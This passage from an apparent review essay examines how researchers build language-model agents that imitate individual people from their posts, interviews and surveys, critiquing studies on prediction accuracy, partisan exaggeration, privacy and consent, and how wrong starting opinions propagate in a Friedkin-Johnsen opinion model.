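Unusually, SocialLLM writes a new persona for every news item. It retrieves the user's most relevant posts, and GPT-4 describes the person in the five dimensions from those posts alone. In one example, a Weibo user responded to a new mortgage policy by asking whose pockets the interest payments were filling. GPT-4 could infer traits including an interest in housing, a direct and questioning style, anger at banks and a belief in fair markets. When Shanghai house prices later jumped, the same user insisted that houses are for living in, not for speculation, which fits the persona well. But both news items were about the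 cost of housing, and a persona based on mortgage comments would be a riskier guide to the user's views on, say, a new school curriculum.

PolicySim relies less on the written persona because the researchers also trained the model on users' real actions. In the first stage, the model learned to reproduce these actions, given the event and the user's profile. For the second stage, the researchers had the untrained model suggest actions for the same situation and kept the suggestions that differed from what the user did. They then used direct preference optimisation, a method that raises the probability of one response relative to another, to make the real action more likely than the suggestions. This pushes the agents away from the model's default behaviour, but all users share one trained model, so the differences between agents still depend on their profiles.

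In *Learning to Make Friends*, no agent corresponds to an individual user. A language model is prompted to write three to five "archetypal" personas for each group of posts, including "inferred motivations", without quoting or paraphrasing the posts. It is also prompted to avoid repetitive personas, so some of the variety among the agents comes from the prompt rather than the users. *Synthia*, by Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues, also bases its personas on real posts, from Bluesky, and uses a language model to write a life story around them. These personas matched the distribution of survey answers in human populations better than those from earlier methods, but this doesn't show how well they match the individual Bluesky users.

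A simulation can also use real data without using anyone's posts. Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, randomly assigned a person from US census data to each account in a real network of Twitter followers. Claude Sonnet 4 then gave each one a political stance, such as "moderate swing voter", based on demographics, so every agent's politics is a guess from group membership.

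### How well a history predicts the person

A user's history should be most useful when they have already commented on something similar. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, tested the harder case, in which the model has to infer a stance from the user's stances on other matters. Their data came from Debate.org, a site where people argued over propositions such as "Euthanasia should be legal" and voted for a side. For each of 5,775 users, they sorted the stances by date, gave a model the oldest 80% and asked it to predict the rest. They removed any older stance too similar in meaning to a test question.

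The score is the macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for "agree" and "disagree". The F1 for "agree" combines the share of the model's "agree" predictions that are right with the share of real "agree" answers that it predicts correctly. Because both answers count equally, a model cannot do well by always choosing the more common one. Random guessing scores about 50.

| What the model received | Average of nine open models | Best model (Phi-4) |
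|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 50.5 | 52.5 |
| Demographics | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| Earlier stances | 56.5 | 62.0 |
| Both | 57.8 | 63.5 |

On average, then, people's earlier stances were hardly more useful for prediction than their demographics, but the results varied widely by topic. For cars and travel, earlier stances helped much more than demographics. For sports and entertainment, demographics helped little, while earlier stances clearly improved the predictions. For jokes and music, demographics were sometimes worse than no information. For politics, religion and society, demographics improved the predictions substantially, and earlier stances added little more.

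Malone and colleagues conclude that political and religious beliefs are more closely tied to social identity. This may be true, but their demographic description included the user's political and religious ideology. Telling a model that someone is a libertarian and an agnostic gives it two broad stances, which are most useful for predicting political and religious beliefs. If the description had included only age, gender, education and income, the user's post history would probably have had a larger advantage.

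The study also shows how a model can exaggerate a person's stated views. In a sample prompt, a young man describes himself as agnostic, rejects the statement that people are the main focus of God, and agrees that humans should rely more on logic than on faith. The model sensibly predicts that he will reject the claim that the universe needs a God to explain it, but its reasoning refers to his "established atheism" even though he called himself agnostic.

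In *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs* (Lee and Goldwasser, 2025), the model could use comments on similar cases. The researchers chose the eight most active commenters in a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Each commenter had judged between 1,782 and 2,857 cases. GPT-4o had to predict whether the person would find the behaviour acceptable. The experiment includes the control that studies of trait scores usually lack, in which the model receives somebody else's data. The table gives the macro F1 for all cases and for controversial ones, in which fewer than 70% of commenters agreed:

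| Comments in the prompt | All cases | Controversial cases |
|---|---|---|
| Random comments by random people | 72.2 | 52.7 |
| Random comments by the person | 75.0 | 55.4 |
| The person's comments on the five most similar cases | 76.8 | 55.7 |
| Similar cases, including ones the person judged differently | 77.4 | 57.5 |
| Cases with a similar conflict of values (SOLAR) | 78.1 | 60.6 |

SOLAR, the method in the bottom row, uses a language model to identify which values conflict in each case, such as a partner's needs and personal freedom, and which one the commenter put first. It can then find a relevant comment on a different topic. For a question about paying for a wedding, it could retrieve a case about family relationships or social appearances, while a search by topic would return only cases about weddings.

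Most of the 78.1 points don't depend on the individual. GPT-4o still scored 72.2 when given comments by random people, because its moral judgements match most people's in clear cases. On controversial cases, which correspond to the questions on which Marta and her neighbours disagree, its score with random comments was close to chance. The person's own history added about 8 points there, a small gain given that each person had left around 2,000 judgements. A small classifier trained for each person on their own judgements scored 60.0 on these cases, so the language model had hardly any advantage over an older method.

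Both experiments compare an agent with what people said in public. *Persona-Based Simulation of Human Opinion at Population Scale* (Li and Conrad, 2026) instead compares agents' answers with people's survey answers, which is a more informative test of whether posts reveal a person's opinions. Its system, SPIRIT, reads public posts and infers personality traits and beliefs about the world, along with a narrative of the person's values and experiences. The survey answers came from members of the Ipsos KnowledgePanel, a nationally representative panel of US adults. The agents matched people's own answers better than demographic personas did and varied in a more human-like way. Posts therefore seem to contain information about individuals beyond the groups they belong to, even when opinions are measured by a survey rather than in a comment thread.

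People like or ignore posts much more often than they write them. For *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, Bojić and colleagues (2026) had 1,511 people in Serbia answer a survey and react to 56 real posts, then showed the same posts to agents with personas based on the survey. The possible reactions included liking, disliking, commenting, sharing and doing nothing. Because some reactions are much more common than others, the researchers emphasised measures that correct for chance, and on these the agents did somewhat better than guessing. The choice of language model made a bigger difference than the level of detail in the persona.

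However, a related preprint, *LLM Agents Predict Social Media Reactions but Do Not Outperform Text Classifiers* (2026), found that agents did not outperform conventional programs that learn from examples of people's reactions. The agents needed no such training, which makes them attractive when no examples exist, such as before a platform introduces a new kind of post. When a researcher has people's past reactions and only wants to predict the next one, a classifier seems the better choice.

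Simulations of whole events are usually tested less strictly. *MIDSim* reproduced the spread of a real controversy, the 2025 leak of reviewers' identities at a machine learning conference, on three platforms. Its total volume of posts and shares was within about 2% to 7% of the real total, far closer than older mathematical models came. Removing the profiles made the comments less like the real ones. On Twitter, for example, the average similarity in meaning fell from 0.64 to 0.57.

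This is weaker evidence for the profiles than it seems. The model ran at temperature 0, with hardly any randomness, so without profiles many agents wrote almost identical comments. Profiles of other people might have fixed that too. The scores also measure the comments under a post as a whole and don't compare each agent with its own user. In the paper's example, the simulated comments were mostly supportive or neutral and lacked some of the opposing views in the real thread, so some users who objected must have had agents that didn't.

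### When more posts make the agent more extreme

In political arguments, agents can err in the other direction. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, built agents for 1,186 X users who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election. Each agent replied to a tweet that the real user had also answered. In one condition, agents received only a score for the user's political leaning; in the other, they received the user's username, bio and 30 tweets, but no score.

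A classifier labelled 50 of each user's tweets as pro-Republican (+1), pro-Democratic (−1) or neutral (0), and the user's score was the average of these labels. Users above 0.25 counted as Republican, those below −0.25 as Democratic, and those in between as neutral. The classifier then labelled the agents' replies in the same way.

With the score alone, most agents gave replies from across the political spectrum, whatever their assigned leaning. The tweets made them much more consistent. DeepSeek's agents for Republican users gave Republican replies about 45% of the time with the score and 95% with the tweets. But for neutral users, the tweets reduced the share of neutral replies from 71% to 13%.

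An agent can be too consistent, scoring higher than the real user it imitates. The researchers define consistency as 1 minus the average loss, where the loss for one reply is $|C - s|/2$, $C$ is the user's category and $s$ is the reply's label. Suppose a Republican user supports the party in 40% of replies and writes neutrally in the rest. Each neutral reply has a loss of 0.5, so the average loss is 0.3 and the user's consistency is 0.7. An agent that supports the party in every reply scores 1. Once given the tweets, the large Mistral and DeepSeek models were more consistent than real users.

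The agents also exaggerated how partisans write. About 87% of the users' tweets had no emoji and 96% had no hashtag, whereas over 49% of the replies by Mistral agents contained them. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did, and hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often. Agents given only the score rarely wrote toxic replies. Agents given the tweets, Google's models in particular, wrote them more often than the users did. About 5% of the users' replies were toxic.

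The researchers also ranked each reply's toxicity against that of the 30 tweets in its prompt. If an agent wrote like its user, half of its replies would be more toxic than the user's typical tweet. With nearly all models, most were. The agents caricatured both left-leaning and right-leaning users, but right-leaning users more.

Nudo and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to training rather than the prompts, arguing that models learn to give extra weight to slogans and labels because these predict the surrounding text so well. Like the similar argument about flattening, this does not follow from the usual training objective. The prompt seems a more likely cause than they allow. It described the bio as reflecting the user's "ideology" and "values" and instructed the model to let it guide the reply. All 30 tweets also came from a collection about the election, so the agent had only political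 information about the user. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that general tweet histories might have led to different results.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits this well. A model tends to treat every political statement in a persona as an instruction for how to behave, even if the person rarely thinks about the subject. Thirty political tweets would then work like thirty instructions to be political. Mixing in tweets on other subjects may not help, since adding a line about loving or hating soccer did not make their survey-based agents any less partisan.

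In the result for neutral users, "neutral" describes how someone writes, which may differ from how they vote. If Marta votes Republican but only 10 of her 50 tweets support Republicans and the other 40 take no side, her score would be 0.2 and she would count as neutral. An agent that replied as a Republican would match her vote but not the way she tweets. Some of the fall from 71% to 13% may have come from agents that recognised a real leaning and then expressed it far more often than the person would.

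### What an account leaves out

Most people write too little for these methods to be tested on them. The Debate.org data originally covered 40,280 users with fewer than five stances each on average. Malone and colleagues kept only users with at least five usable stances, who made up 14% of the users but accounted for 62% of the stances. Nudo and colleagues required 50 earlier tweets, and Lee and Goldwasser studied only the eight most active people in a huge community. The evidence therefore comes from people who like to share their opinions, and an agent for a quiet user like Marta would probably be less accurate.

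Cleaning the data can remove even more. To exclude giveaways and everyday chatter, Zhang and colleagues kept only past posts that had a hashtag and did not contain certain words typical of uninformative posts. They found only one irrelevant post in a sample of 100, so the filter worked as intended. But it would also have deleted all five of Marta's posts, including the one about the power cut.

Reweighting can partly correct for groups that are underrepresented in the data. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) write personas from long-term social media data, discard poor ones and resample the rest so that the collection resembles a real population. If rural nurses are too rare in the data, for example, resampling can give more weight to the few who post. But this assumes that rural nurses who post think like those who don't,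 and resampling can't test that assumption.

People also write posts for an audience. Marta's patients, colleagues and neighbours can read her account, and if most of her neighbours dislike the wind farm, she has a good reason to post about tomatoes instead. She might still tell an anonymous survey that she supports it. An agent could therefore match what Marta would post or what she thinks, and these need different tests. The comparison by Li and Conrad with survey answers is closer to a test of what people think, while the one by Nudo and colleagues with real replies tests what they post. Agents in a simulated online argument need to match what people would post. An agent that reproduced Marta's public silence would be of little use for forecasting a local referendum, because the forecast depends on what people think.

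Labels from −1 to 1 make this worse because people who said nothing still get a value. A 0 can mean that the person has weighed both sides and is undecided, that they don't care, that they care but keep quiet, or that the system failed to find the right post. A good argument might change the mind of someone who is undecided, but someone who cares and keeps quiet has already decided. A fourth label for "no evidence" would at least separate missing data from the other cases, and the researcher could leave those agents without a stance or try several. The choice can affect the outcome of the simulation because agents that start with the wrong stance also influence others.

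### Consent and politics that users never disclosed

Unlike survey panelists and interviewees, the users behind most post-based agents don't know that a researcher will use their words. *MIDSim* collected its data in line with privacy regulations and the platforms' policies, and Lee and Goldwasser anonymised the commenters. These precautions are reasonable, but neither involves asking the users for permission. Removing names also offers limited protection if the data contains a person's exact words, since searching for a sentence may lead back to the account. Nudo and colleagues even included the usernames in their prompts and told the model to adopt them as its identity.

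Unlike an ordinary dataset, an agent produces new statements in someone's voice. If Marta's agent denounces the wind farm and somebody connects it with her, she has to answer for an opinion she doesn't hold. Lee and Goldwasser recognise part of this risk when they warn that a model could misrepresent people based on a limited history. An agent's memory can also contain information about people who don't have an account. Marta's first post, for example, reveals her father's medical condition.

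Building an agent may also reveal things the user chose not to say. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell Republicans from Democrats by what people wrote about other subjects. The study used 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated their party and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were popular in either a conservative or a Democratic community. GPT-4o guessed the party from one text at a time and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then took a majority vote among the model's most confident guesses about each user.

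Using only non-political texts, the models scored a macro F1 of 68.5 on Debate.org and 79.9 on Reddit, where guessing would give 50. With political texts, the scores were 75.0 and 82.9, so leaving those texts out made little difference on Reddit. Texts about religion, economics and health were especially revealing, and those about sports, music and fashion were less so. Some of the most revealing words, such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift", were not political in themselves.

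The Reddit result probably overstates the risk for an average person, because the users were active and popular in partisan communities and the model had to choose between only two parties. People with mixed political views, or none, would be harder to classify, although a model that must pick a party would still assign them one. Even so, deleting political posts would not stop an agent built from the remaining posts from reflecting a user's politics. In a stricter check, the researchers removed texts with possible political content, and the models remained accurate.

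Collecting the posts is also becoming easier. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) reports that a model with web access can open a profile and estimate the owner's demographics by itself. A model wrote some of the test posts, with instructions to reflect an invented person's gender, age, education and politics, and demographics are probably easier to infer from such posts than from real ones. The paper raises concerns about consent, transparency and privacy. An inference can harm the person it describes whether or not it is correct. If the system wrongly records Marta as an opponent of the wind farm, she can't correct the entry unless someone tells her that her agent exists.

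## What do interviews leave out?

An interviewer can ask about subjects that people never post about. In the study by Park and colleagues, agents built from two-hour interviews predicted the attitudes people report in surveys better than agents with demographic personas did. But many survey questions are about general positions that people have already considered. An interview may not reveal what someone would do when two things they care about conflict.

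Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *Adaptive Interviewing for Persona Simulation in LLMs*, tested this with 46 adults. Each of them had a one-hour interview led by a language model. It began with ten open questions on matters such as fears, stress, relationships and value conflicts. The model then asked follow-up questions about whatever seemed unclear or revealing, often referring to the person's own words. Afterwards, participants answered 25 dilemmas that the researchers had adapted from psychological studies, such as whether to divide money equally or by contribution. GPT-5 had to predict each person's answers:

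| What GPT-5 received | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2 |
| Answers to the ten core questions | 39.5 |
| Full transcript, with follow-ups | 40.0 |
| A summary of the interview | 38.8 |
| *No model: the most common answer among the other participants* | *40.7* |

With the full transcript, GPT-5 scored 0.8 points higher than without any persona. The 95% confidence interval is −2.4 to 4.1 points, so a large gain is unlikely. People who talked more were no easier to predict.

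On seven questions with a five-point scale, the transcript even seemed to make predictions worse. GPT-5 came within one point of the person's answer 81% of the time without a persona and 68% of the time with the transcript. This is probably because a model without information stays near the middle of the scale, where it is seldom far off, while a transcript makes it more likely to take a side.

### Searching the transcripts for the answers

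These scores can't show whether GPT-5 overlooked useful information or the interviews never contained it. Su and colleagues therefore had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine the transcripts in two audits. Both covered the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas, which gave 782 combinations of person and question.

In the blind audit, the auditor did not know what the person had answered:

1. It read the transcript and one dilemma, and decided whether anything the person had said was relevant to the choice.
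2. If so, it rated the strength of this evidence from 1 to 3 and named the option that the evidence favoured.
3. The researchers compared this option with the person's real answer.

The auditor found evidence in 404 of the 782 cases. In 287 of them, the evidence was only an indirect disposition, such as a general liking for order. In 108 it was a value or habit that clearly applied, and in just 9 the person had said something explicit about that kind of situation. The evidence pointed to the person's real answer in 35% of cases, while the majority answer was right in 48%. Following what people said about themselves would therefore have been less accurate than ignoring the interviews and choosing the most popular option. The majority answer reflects how most people respond to a particular dilemma, which a transcript recorded beforehand can't contain.

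The informed audit started from the 453 wrong predictions that GPT-5 had made with the full transcript:

1. The auditor saw the person's real answer and GPT-5's explanation of its prediction, and looked for anything in the transcript that would separate the options.
2. If there was nothing, it labelled the error an elicitation gap, meaning that the interview had not brought out the necessary information.
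3. If there was something, it decided whether GPT-5 had failed to find the evidence, to combine it with the rest or to reason from it correctly.

By this count, 85% of the errors were elicitation gaps and about 7% were failures of reasoning. The first audit found evidence far more often because it counted anything that leaned towards one option as evidence. For example, a remark about valuing fairness is relevant to dividing money, but it doesn't show whether the person would prefer an equal split or a split by contribution, since people call both fair.

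GPT-5 was more accurate when its explanation cited a follow-up answer, but apparently because those questions were easier anyway. With all 46 participants, it was right 44.5% of the time when it cited a follow-up answer and 39.7% when it cited only core answers. Su and colleagues then checked the majority answer, which uses no transcript, and found that it was right 47.5% and 40.2% of the time on the same two sets of cases. An earlier version of the study, with 20 participants, was more favorable to follow-ups, because its figures of 45.5% and 39.3% suggested that they helped whenever the model used them.

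### Recovering a type and predicting a choice

The follow-ups did help GPT-5 guess participants' personality types. Participants had also reported their Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 categories in a popular personality scheme, and GPT-5 picked the two most likely types for each person. One of the two was right for 15 participants (32.6%) when GPT-5 had only the core answers, and for 25 (54.3%) when it also had the follow-ups. They improved its predictions of the dilemmas by only half a point.

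This suggests that the interviews revealed more about how people see themselves in general than about how they decide in a particular case. A personality type summarises a person's self-description, which is what an interview collects. However, the gain was uncertain (95% interval 4 to 39 points) and may not extend to other personality measures. When GPT-5 classified each participant as high or low on the Big Five traits, the follow-ups added only about one point. People who know their Myers-Briggs type may also describe themselves in its terms.

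One of the dilemmas shows why a description of someone's values can leave a choice open. It asks how the participant responds to a friend who keeps cancelling plans. Suppose Marta has told the interviewer that she is loyal to her friends and dislikes arguments, and that she can choose between these options (the wording is invented):

- A. Tell the friend that the cancellations bother her.
- B. Say nothing and suggest another date.
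- C. Stop making plans with this friend.

Both of Marta's statements are true whichever option she picks. B seems the obvious prediction because it keeps the friendship and avoids an argument. But she may pick A if she thinks that loyal friends are honest with each other, or C if she feels that the friend has been disloyal, since C also avoids an argument. Her choice depends on how many cancellations she tolerates, what excuses the friend gives and how much she minds an awkward conversation compared with another wasted evening. The interview would have to cover at least one of these to help predict what she does.

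When the transcript leaves a choice open, the model has to base its answer on something else. Su and colleagues found some of GPT-5's defaults in errors it made even though the transcript contained evidence for the person's choice. In the dilemma about the friend, it chose to talk and repair the friendship, while participants withdrew or set a boundary. In a legal case with too little evidence, it insisted on correct procedure, while participants were more cautious. These answers resemble a helpful chatbot's advice more than a stereotype of the participant's age group or nationality.

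People's choices also vary more than their stated values would suggest. Five pairs of dilemmas posed a similar conflict twice with the options rearranged, and participants took the same side in both only 33% of the time, compared with about 29% for random answers under the scoring rules. This suggests that a general preference for, say, privacy over convenience determines few of these choices. The 33% figure doesn't measure test-retest consistency, because the two dilemmas in a pair may raise different considerations. When GPT-5 predicted a person's choices from the full transcript, it chose the same side in both dilemmas 48% of the time, so its simulated people were more consistent than the real ones.

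### Adaptive and fixed questions

A skilled interviewer might uncover the missing details by asking follow-up questions. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, a preregistered study that randomly assigned homeowners to an adaptive or a fixed interview about their windows and doors. In the adaptive interview, 139 people talked to an AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions, while 154 people in the fixed interview answered set questions on the same topics. The fixed questions were also open-ended, and people answered them aloud, so the comparison isolates the effect of the follow-ups fairly well.

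By the usual standards, the adaptive interviews were clearly better than the fixed ones. People spoke for 8.1 minutes on average instead of 4.3 and covered more themes. For about the same budget, the adaptive interviews revealed 238 distinct customer needs, compared with 188 for the fixed ones.

The researchers then built a digital twin of each participant. The twins had to rate two mailed advertisements and two commercials, and rank two sets of marketing claims, none of which the interviews had mentioned. The score for rankings runs from −1 for the reverse of the person's order to 1 for the same order:

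| Interview group | What the twin received | Accuracy of ratings | Agreement on rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Demographics | 0.726 | 0.260 |
| Fixed | Demographics, interview and trait scales | 0.742 | 0.344 |
| Adaptive | Demographics | 0.731 | 0.314 |
| Adaptive | Demographics, interview and trait scales | 0.743 | 0.345 |

Twins with an interview did somewhat better than those with demographics alone, although neither of these gains was statistically significant in the adaptive group. The follow-up questions made no difference to the twins' accuracy. Deng and colleagues conclude that the topics an interview covers matter more for prediction than how adaptive its questions are. But the fuller personas also included questionnaire scores for traits such as price consciousness, so part of the gain may have come from those scores.

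It is also unclear how well the twins captured differences between people. The table compares them with demographic personas, not with the average rating, which did better than the twins in the studies Ahn and colleagues reanalysed. In a separate analysis of whether the twins' ratings put people in the right order, the team had to drop 8 of the 20 rating questions because everyone's ratings were identical in at least one condition or resampled dataset. More than a hundred real people are unlikely to have all given the same rating, so the identical ratings presumably came from twins.

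An interview may also collect the wrong kind of answer for this task. When a language model scored the written explanations from 0 (intuitive) to 4 (analytical), people averaged 1.31 and their twins 2.18 for the mailed advertisements. Deng and colleagues suggest that interviews draw out considered accounts of past decisions, while people react to an advertisement within seconds. If so, more probing would produce more reflection but little information about that reaction.

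The extra reflection is still valuable to a researcher who wants to understand people. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026), 571 people in Germany discussed migration with an AI interviewer and then took a long standard survey on the subject. The interviews revealed ways of thinking that the survey missed, including marked differences between groups with similar attitudes. For example, two people may both want less immigration, one because she can't find a flat and the other because he grew up hearing that view from his family. An agent that wasn't given their reasons could still give the right answer for both, but it would probably fail to predict what might change their minds.

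### Predicting a change of mind

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 54 people. A chatbot interviewed them about health care, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what may be built where). In one task, models inferred a view the person already held, such as whether more accurate technology would make them more or less favourable to cameras. In the other, models predicted how the person's position would change under new conditions, such as the operator keeping footage for only two days. Participants had answered these questions in a separate survey. A predicted position counted as correct if it was within 2 points of the person's answer on a ten-point scale, and a predicted weight for a reason counted as correct if it was within 1 point on a five-point scale.

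| Prediction based on | Existing views (% correct) | Views under new conditions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| The same people's answers two weeks later | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the person's interview | 76.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o with the person's interview | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o with the person's interview on another topic | 58.6 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4o with demographics only | 58.5 | 39.8 |
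| The most common answer | 65.8 | 58.2 |

The interviews did contain information about individuals. When GPT-4o was given someone else's interview on the same topic, its score on the second task fell from 63.1% to 39.3%. But its score with the right interview was only about 5 points higher than always giving the most common answer would score, and several models did no better than that baseline. The prompt with the interview also included survey answers, which may account for part of the gain over demographics.

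GPT-4o predicted people's existing views no better with their interviews on a different topic than with demographics alone. An interview about health care therefore seems to give this model little help in predicting someone's views on zoning.

The most common error was to predict no change. On health care, GPT-4o correctly judged whether a person's position would change in 49% of cases, compared with 80% for people's own repeated answers. It was much better at predicting the direction of a change, at 89%. Using the whole transcript instead of five question-and-answer pairs raised the score for existing views by about 5 points, which could be chance, and moved the score for changed views by no more than one point. The human figures come from only 13 people, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

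### Why survey attitudes are different

These results don't contradict the finding by Park and colleagues that interviews help agents predict survey attitudes. Deng and colleagues point out that the two-hour interviews in that study covered many of the same areas as the survey used to test the agents, including political views, values and family. If Marta has talked about politics for ten minutes, a survey question about government spending is close to something she has already said, while a dilemma about a friend or a reaction to a commercial is further from what she said. Survey answers are also fairly stable, which makes them easier to infer from a conversation held on another day.

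The study by Su and colleagues is too small to settle the matter alone. It had 46 participants, 36 of them between 20 and 30 years old. The transcript lowered accuracy by about 3 points in the first group of 20 and raised it by about 4 in the second group of 26, who answered slightly reworded questions. Both differences could be due to chance, but they show how much results can vary between groups this small.

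The choice of dilemmas may matter more. The researchers wrote the final versions themselves and did not ask participants to answer them again later, so we can't compare the 40% with how often people would repeat their own answers. But even if people often changed their answers, GPT-5 should have done somewhat better with the transcript than with no persona. Dilemmas about everyday purchases or financial risks might give different results.

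GPT-5 made most of the predictions, but an open model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, did no better. It scored 35.7% with the full transcript and 37.2% without any persona. The result is therefore probably not due to a weakness specific to GPT-5, though a later model might find connections that both missed.

That possibility also affects the audits, because an auditor that misses a subtle connection will report that the transcript contained no relevant evidence. A second auditor from a different model family attributed even more of the errors, about 90%, to elicitation gaps. The two auditors agreed reasonably well on whether evidence existed but less well on how to classify the errors, and two language models could both miss the same evidence. Human readers checked some of GPT-5's labels but did not repeat the audits. The 85% figure is therefore less certain than the finding that the transcripts barely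 improved the predictions.

### Asking about past decisions

If interviews lack information about decisions, interviewers can ask about them. For example, an interviewer could ask Marta about the last time a friend let her down, what she did and what would have made her act differently, rather than what she values in a friendship. Her answer might show how she weighs honesty against keeping the peace, which a list of values doesn't show.

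The first attempt at this barely improved predictions. The 26 people in the second group also answered fixed follow-up questions about past trade-offs. GPT-5 cited these answers in 59% of its explanations, compared with 38% for the adaptive follow-ups. But it predicted 39.4% of the dilemmas correctly with the fixed follow-ups, 40.2% with the adaptive ones and 39.1% with neither. A handful of questions can't cover 25 different dilemmas, and a story about choosing between two jobs may be no more useful than a general statement of values for predicting how someone would respond to a friend who cancels.

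Past decisions seem more useful when they closely resemble the new one. Lee and Goldwasser found that Reddit users' judgements on similar conflicts of values helped to predict how they judged controversial cases. Deng and colleagues also gave twins the person's response to one commercial before asking about the other, and did the same with the advertisements and the claims. The accuracy of ratings rose from 0.743 to 0.787, but agreement on rankings hardly improved. One response may mainly show whether someone rates everything highly, which doesn't help with a ranking.

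Even a person's own reasons don't fully determine their answer. In a further test, the twins also received the person's explanation of the response they had to predict. Their agreement on rankings rose to 0.611, still well short of 1.

To ask about similar decisions, the researcher also has to know roughly what decisions the agent will face. For a simulation of the wind farm argument, an interviewer could ask Marta how she acted in earlier local disputes and whether she spoke up when her neighbours disagreed with her. But no interview could cover every kind of decision for an agent meant to answer any question.

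## Where should an agent's opinion on an event come from?

An agent in a simulation of one local argument doesn't have to answer every possible question. It mainly needs a position on the event when the simulation begins, and a researcher can obtain that in three ways:

- Measure it by asking the source person.
- Sample it by drawing a value for each agent from a known distribution, such as the results of a poll.
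- Infer it by letting a model guess from the person's demographics, traits, posts or other beliefs.

The researcher could measure Marta's opinion by asking her one question about the wind farm. If the agent were only meant to predict her answer, asking her would make the agent unnecessary. But asking makes sense if the researcher wants to know how opinions in the county change once people start arguing, because the simulation then only has to produce the changes.

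Many simulations use simpler methods. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), ordinary agents start with a random opinion of −1, 0 or 1. Composta and colleagues gave every agent the opinions of its political coalition. A system that labels stances from posts could easily start Marta's agent as an opponent.

### What a wrong start does to the outcome

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a mathematical model in 1990 that describes how opinions change in a group of people who listen to each other but remain attached to their first opinion. In the version that *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) uses, the opinion of person $i$ in the next round is

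$$x_i(t+1) = (1-\theta_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + \theta_i\,x_i(0)$$

Here $x_j(t)$ is the current opinion of person $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that $i$ gives to it. Each person's weights add up to 1. The stubbornness $\theta_i$ is the weight on the person's own starting opinion, $x_i(0)$. It ranges from 0, where the person only averages what others think, to 1, where the person's opinion never changes.

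Suppose Marta fully supports the wind farm (1) and her neighbour Dale is mostly against it (−0.6). They listen only to each other, and both have a stubbornness of 0.5. In the first round they both move to 0.2. Their starting opinions still count in every round, so they then move apart again and settle after a few more rounds at about 0.47 and −0.07. Each final opinion is two thirds of the person's own starting opinion plus one third of the other's.

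The same calculation gives very different results if the researcher gets the start wrong:

| How the agents start | Marta's start | Dale's start | Marta settles at | Dale settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With their real opinions | 1 | −0.6 | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Both neutral, for lack of evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With each other's opinions | −0.6 | 1 | −0.07 | 0.47 |
| Marta as a typical rural Republican | −1 | −0.6 | −0.87 | −0.73 |

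The neutral agents all start at 0, so they stay there. In the last row, stereotyping Marta also makes Dale a firmer opponent than he really is. In this model, whenever everyone is at least slightly stubborn and influence can travel from any person to any other, the final opinions are weighted averages of the starting ones. Discussion therefore can't correct a wrong starting opinion, and it passes part of the error on to other people.

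*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) notes that experiments with small and medium-sized groups have supported the model, and such experimental support is unusual in this field. The tutorial also allows the opinion that anchors a person to differ from the first one they express, for instance because the media keep influencing them. In that case, asking Marta for her opinion on the first day wouldn't fully reveal the opinion she will return to.

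### Drawing opinions from a poll

If a poll finds that 40% of the county supports the wind farm, a program can give that position to a random 40% of the agents. The totals then match the poll, but an agent gets its source person's opinion only by luck. In the third row of the table, Marta and Dale have each other's opinions, and the average outcome is still correct because they are equally influential.

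Now suppose Dale never changes his mind. With the real starting opinions, he stays at −0.6, Marta settles at 0.2, and the average is −0.2. With the opinions swapped, he stays at 1, Marta still settles at 0.2, and the average is 0.6. The swap keeps the starting distribution of opinions exactly right, but the final average is on the wrong side of zero.

A poll that gives results by party or age would help somewhat, since the program could draw each agent's opinion from people in the same group. But if most rural Republicans oppose the wind farm, Marta's agent would still usually start out opposing it.

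An ordinary random number generator should draw each agent's opinion. Jang, Kim and Lee tried eight ways of getting GPT-4o to sample from a distribution stated in the prompt, including reminders, examples and a step-by-step procedure. With each method, an average of at least 43% of the answers would have had to change to match the target. When the model described the distribution in a single reply, the figure was only 3%. The step-by-step procedure failed because it relied on the model to pick a random number.

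Simulations that cover several issues need agents whose opinions fit together as real people's do. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), agents with written personas hold opinions that fit together too neatly, and members of the same party are too much alike. Adding noise to their answers did not fix this, but giving the agents stable differences within each party helped, although the tests covered only US political surveys. So if chance makes one Republican agent favour wind power, the agent should keep that position and hold other opinions that plausibly go with it.

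### Can a model guess where people start?

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested separately whether models can guess people's starting stances and whether they can predict how a real starting stance changes. They recruited 391 people in the UK, with a mix of gender, age and ethnicity like that of the whole population. The three topics were universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, the participants went through the same steps:

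1. They rated a statement such as "Everyone should receive Universal Basic Income" from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and said how familiar they were with the topic. A random half saw the opposite statement.
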